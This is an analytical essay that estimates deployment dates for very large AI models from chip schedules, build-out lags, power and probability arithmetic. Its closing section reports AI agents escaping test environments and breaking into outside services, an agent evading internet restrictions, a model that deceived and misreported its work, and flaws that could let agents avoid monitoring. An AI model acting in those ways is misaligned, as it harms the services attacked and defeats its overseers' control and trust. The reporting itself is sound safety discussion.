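The calendar applies the earliest-date rule to a company with roughly OpenAI's needs. It assumes that the build-out lag is 18 to 21 months, as for OpenAI's GB200 fleet, and that the company secured its sites in 2024 or 2025. It also assumes that each user gets 80 tokens a second and that each parameter takes four bits.

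The count starts for Ironwood at general availability, around the end of 2025, and for Rubin in the quarter from August to October 2026, when Nvidia made its first production shipments. For Kyber, it starts at the originally planned date plus the delay of 12 months or more that SemiAnalysis reported. It could start even later, since TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026) gives 2028 as the earliest possible year.

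Suppose training of the 30-trillion-parameter model starts on 1 December 2026, on a cluster the size of Abilene or Colossus 2. Pretraining takes three months and the later stages two, as they did for Grok 4.5:

1 December 2026 + 3 months + 2 months = 1 May 2027

Pretraining the 240-trillion-parameter model requires 3 gigawatts, which a company might have by the end of 2027 if it links several sites. If pretraining starts in January 2028, the same five months end in June 2028.

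All the dates in the next table except those for first availability are arithmetic from these assumptions.

| Step | Ironwood pods | Rubin in Oberon racks | Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First availability | December 2025 | August to October 2026 | July to December 2028 (reported delay) |
| Build-out lag | 18 to 21 months | 18 to 21 months | 18 to 21 months |
| Enough systems (arithmetic: sum of the two rows above) | June to September 2027 | February to July 2028 | January to September 2030 |
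| Power | Ready as chips arrive | Ready as racks arrive | April 2028 to May 2029, in new halls |
| 30T model trained (arithmetic) | May 2027 | May 2027 | May 2027 |
| 30T flagship (arithmetic: latest of systems, power and model) | June to September 2027 | February to July 2028 | January to September 2030 |
| 240T model trained (arithmetic) | June 2028 | June 2028 | June 2028 |
| 240T flagship (arithmetic: latest of systems, power and model) | June 2028, if much larger slices work | Too slow at about 31 tokens a second; June to July 2028 if users accept that | January to September 2030 |

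The power dates for Kyber assume that a developer starts building halls for the denser racks in December 2026 and works at the pace of Colossus 2 or Abilene. Even at the slower pace, the developer would finish the halls before enough racks arrived.

### Thirty trillion parameters

A company that can buy both TPUs and Rubin racks can deploy at the earlier date, between June and September 2027. The Nvidia-only date is eight to ten months later, the same as the gap between the two systems' first availability, because the calendar assumes an equal lag after availability for both. The gap will be larger if Google installs TPUs faster than Nvidia's customers install racks, but it could disappear if Google's shortage of power slows its sites.

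The starting points also differ slightly. General cloud access to the GB200 came about two months after the first deliveries. If the same was true of Ironwood, counting from its first deliveries would make the hardware date about two months earlier, between April and July 2027. In the best case, the model would then be the last input to be ready.

The Rubin date may be too early. UDN's *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈* reports an industry rumour that a shortage of HBM4 has pushed Rubin's volume ramp from the end of 2026 into the first half of 2027, and that the GB300 is still the main product. A six-month delay would move the flagship date to between August 2028 and January 2029.

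Nvidia's results make a delay of that length seem unlikely. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter, and Observer reports that its racks are already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle. But Rubin still made up less than a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter, so older systems could remain the main product for some months even if Rubin's production is on schedule. Nvidia also expects its profit margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter as Rubin shipments grow, which suggests it doesn't expect them to stall.

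Anthropic could also serve the model on Amazon's Trainium3. Most of the 2026 chips go into 64-chip systems with 9.2 terabytes of memory each. Two of these systems in a pipeline could hold the model's 15 terabytes of weights and leave 3.4 terabytes for KV caches. One pass would take about 53 milliseconds, so at three tokens per pass users would get at most 57 tokens a second. That speed might be acceptable, but the remaining memory would hold few long conversations, and Anthropic did not expect large numbers of the chips until late 2026. Trainium3 is therefore unlikely to let Anthropic deploy the model earlier than Ironwood would, though it could add capacity.

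### Two hundred and forty trillion parameters

At four bits per parameter, the larger model's weights take up 120 terabytes. With half the memory reserved for caches, an Ironwood slice needs 240 terabytes of HBM:

240,000 GB ÷ 192 GB per chip = 1,250 chips

That rounds up to 20 of Google's 64-chip cubes, or 1,280 chips. Reading all their memory still takes 26 milliseconds. But data has to cross about 18 links to reach the farthest chip, compared with ten in a 256-chip slice, and the memory formula doesn't include this delay. Deployment on Ironwood in June 2028 is therefore only a possibility. Google's next generation of TPUs, which Anthropic expects to receive from 2027, may make that date easier to meet.

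With ordinary Rubin racks, the model needs a pipeline of 12. By Nesov's formula, one pass takes:

(12 + 1) × 15 ms ÷ 2 = 97.5 ms

At three tokens per pass, users would get about 31 tokens a second, not counting any delay between racks. A company could offer this as a slow, expensive model, but probably not as its flagship.

Four Kyber racks with two-die packages have 221 terabytes of memory. They can hold the model if weights take up 54% of it instead of half. A pass would then take about 34 milliseconds, just within the 37.5 allowed. Nvidia's customers could therefore serve this model at full speed even without the cancelled four-die chip, but not before 2030 on the reported schedule.

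The company would probably need a larger fleet too. Nesov's 240-trillion-parameter model has 7.9 trillion active parameters and the 30-trillion one has 3.8 trillion, so each token takes about 2.1 times as much computation. If the company needs 2.1 times as many systems and deliveries rise steadily, the lag grows by a factor of the square root of 2.1, to between 26 and 30 months. The date for Ironwood stays at June 2028, because the systems are ready by the time the model is. The date for slow service on Rubin moves to between October 2028 and April 2029.

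Nesov also estimates the price of such a model. He assumes that Mythos 5, priced at $10 per million input tokens, is his 2026 model with 1.3 trillion active parameters. The 2028 model has six times as many, but he calculates that computation on the GB200 costs about 1.8 times as much as on Rubin, so the price would be about 3.3 times as high, or $33 per million input tokens. The number of active parameters in Mythos 5 is a guess, and Anthropic could reduce the profit margin included in its price. Still, a price in that range would make a company more likely to sell the model first to a limited group of customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

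### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table recalculates the dates for the 30-trillion-parameter model. Every date is again arithmetic.

| Assumption changed | Ironwood | Rubin in Oberon racks | Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | June to September 2027 | February to July 2028 | January to September 2030 |
| Lag of 12 months | May 2027 | August to October 2027 | July to December 2029 |
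| Lag of 24 months | December 2027 | August to October 2028 | July to December 2030 |
| Kyber on its original schedule | No change | No change | January to September 2029 |
| 40 or 100 tokens a second | No change | No change | No change |
| 8-bit weights | No change | No change | No change |
| A quarter of the hardware is enough | May 2027 | May to September 2027 | April to November 2029 |
| Three times the hardware is needed | July to December 2028 | March to October 2029 | February to December 2031 |
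| New site started in December 2026 | April 2028 to May 2029 | April 2028 to May 2029 | No change |

With a one-year lag, a company that has only Nvidia hardware can deploy the model in 2027. A two-year lag delays deployment to late 2028, but the lag alone can't delay it to 2029. Kyber's schedule doesn't affect the date as long as the model runs on ordinary Rubin racks.

The size of the user base affects the date more. The wait grows with the square root of the amount of hardware needed, so a company that needs three times as much as OpenAI did waits 31 to 36 months, which moves the Rubin date to 2029.

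OpenAI's total capacity roughly tripled in 2025, so tripled needs are realistic. But suppliers are also delivering more. Rubin's first-quarter revenue was about 1.8 times Blackwell's. If OpenAI's deliveries rise by that factor while its needs triple, the lag is:

18 to 21 months × √(3 ÷ 1.8) ≈ 23 to 27 months

That gives a date between July 2028 and January 2029. Revenue is only a rough guide to the number of racks, because a Rubin rack may cost more than a Blackwell one. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI's share of the racks stays the same, which depends on its contracts.

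A company that starts work on a new site only in December 2026 may also have to wait until 2029, whichever chips it has ordered, unless it rents space or whole machines.

Token speed and the number of bits don't affect the table because it assumes three tokens per pass. At only 1.5, ordinary Rubin racks are still fast enough with 4-bit weights, but with 8-bit weights users would get only 58 tokens a second. A company that insisted on 80 would have to wait for Rubin Ultra. Two Oberon racks with the two-die version of that chip would nearly reach it, at about 78. Nvidia plans to start selling the chip in the second half of 2027, so enough of these racks would be running between January and September 2029. The 2029 date therefore returns for a company of OpenAI's size only if the model both produces 1.5 tokens per pass and uses 8-bit weights.

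These choices matter more for the 240-trillion-parameter model. If users accept 40 tokens a second instead of 80, a company can serve it on Oberon racks with Rubin Ultra, which moves the date for Nvidia's customers from 2030 to 2029. If the model needs 8-bit weights, even Kyber can't reach 80 tokens a second, so the company has to accept a lower speed or wait for Nvidia's Feynman generation.

### When several dates are uncertain

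The latest of several estimated dates is usually too early as an estimate for the whole project. Suppose the racks, the power and the model each have a 50% chance of being ready by the end of 2027, and the three are independent. The chance that all of them are ready is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

For the whole project to have an even chance of being on time, each of the three inputs needs about a 79% chance. A project planned by combining three median dates will therefore usually run late, even if each median is right.

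The inputs aren't really independent. A fall in investment could delay all three, and easy financing could speed them all up. To see the effect, suppose conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. In good conditions each input has an 80% chance of being ready, and in bad conditions a 20% chance. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all three are ready is now:

½ × 0.8³ + ½ × 0.2³ = 26%

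If one cause controlled all three completely, the chance would be 50%.

A second vendor gives a company another way to succeed. If two paths are independent and each has a 12.5% chance of being ready, the chance that at least one is ready is 1 − 0.875², or 23%. But TPUs and Rubin both depend on TSMC and on the same three memory manufacturers. If each path has the 26% chance above, adding a second raises the chance that at least one is ready to 45% if the two are independent, but only to 39% if the same good or bad conditions affect both. Shared causes therefore make a single path more likely to succeed, but reduce how much a second path adds.

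Combining the constraints affects some dates in the calendar more than others. For Rubin, a 30-trillion-parameter model should be trained nine months or more before the racks are ready, and many buildings already have power. If the racks have a 50% chance of being ready by a certain date, power 90% and the model 95%, the chance that all three are ready is 43%, so the racks' date is a fairly good estimate of the deployment date. For Ironwood, the model's date and the first possible hardware date are only a month apart. Deployment in June 2027 requires both to go well, so September seems more realistic.

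### OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

The hardware date is the earliest a model could be deployed, because a company with enough machines and a trained model can still decide not to release it. OpenAI did this in 2026, and also paused training twice.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of four other services. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored these workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said the new security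 standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. On 3 September, 16 days after the announcement, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says a limited set of organisations would get it first, and all paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days". Outsiders can't tell how much earlier the release would have come without the pause.

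The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no internet access got around the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

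During this pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which the company fixed. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

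OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and that it sometimes misreported what it had done or went beyond its authorised task. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint adds that this was not the model in the September incident.

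OpenAI kept working on the underlying model for later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The cancelled version could have come out on any day in October, so users waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a new version of Astra.

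The next table compares these delays with the hardware lags.

| Delay | Length |
|---|---|
| August pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks |
| September pause | 11 days |
| Planned GPT-6.1 release to GPT-6.2 (arithmetic) | 2.5 to 7 weeks |
| Training a replacement model from the beginning (hypothetical, arithmetic) | About 5 months |
| Reported Kyber delay | More than 12 months |
| GB200 build-out for OpenAI | 18 to 21 months |

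The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, while hardware took more than 20 times as long to reach the volume OpenAI needed. But the cancelled model was an update to one that OpenAI had already released. A serious fault in a new and much larger model could take longer to correct, especially if the developer had to repeat pretraining.

Chip deliveries also continue while a developer pauses or corrects a model, so the two waits can overlap. In the calendar, a company that depends on Rubin has its 30-trillion-parameter model in May 2027 and enough racks to deploy it in February 2028 at the earliest. It could spend nine months on safety work without delaying the release. A company with Ironwood has only one month to spare in the best case, so a seven-week delay would postpone its flagship by about three weeks. Safety work is therefore most likely to determine the release date for the companies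 that get hardware earliest.

More pauses are possible. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems for safety, said on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

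Safety measures can also increase how much hardware a company needs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring in its research environments takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it checks. If a company needed the same monitoring for all its users, its serving fleet would have to be about 20% larger. If deliveries rose steadily, this would lengthen a lag of 18 to 21 months to 20 to 23 months. The extra two months would be longer than OpenAI's two training pauses combined.
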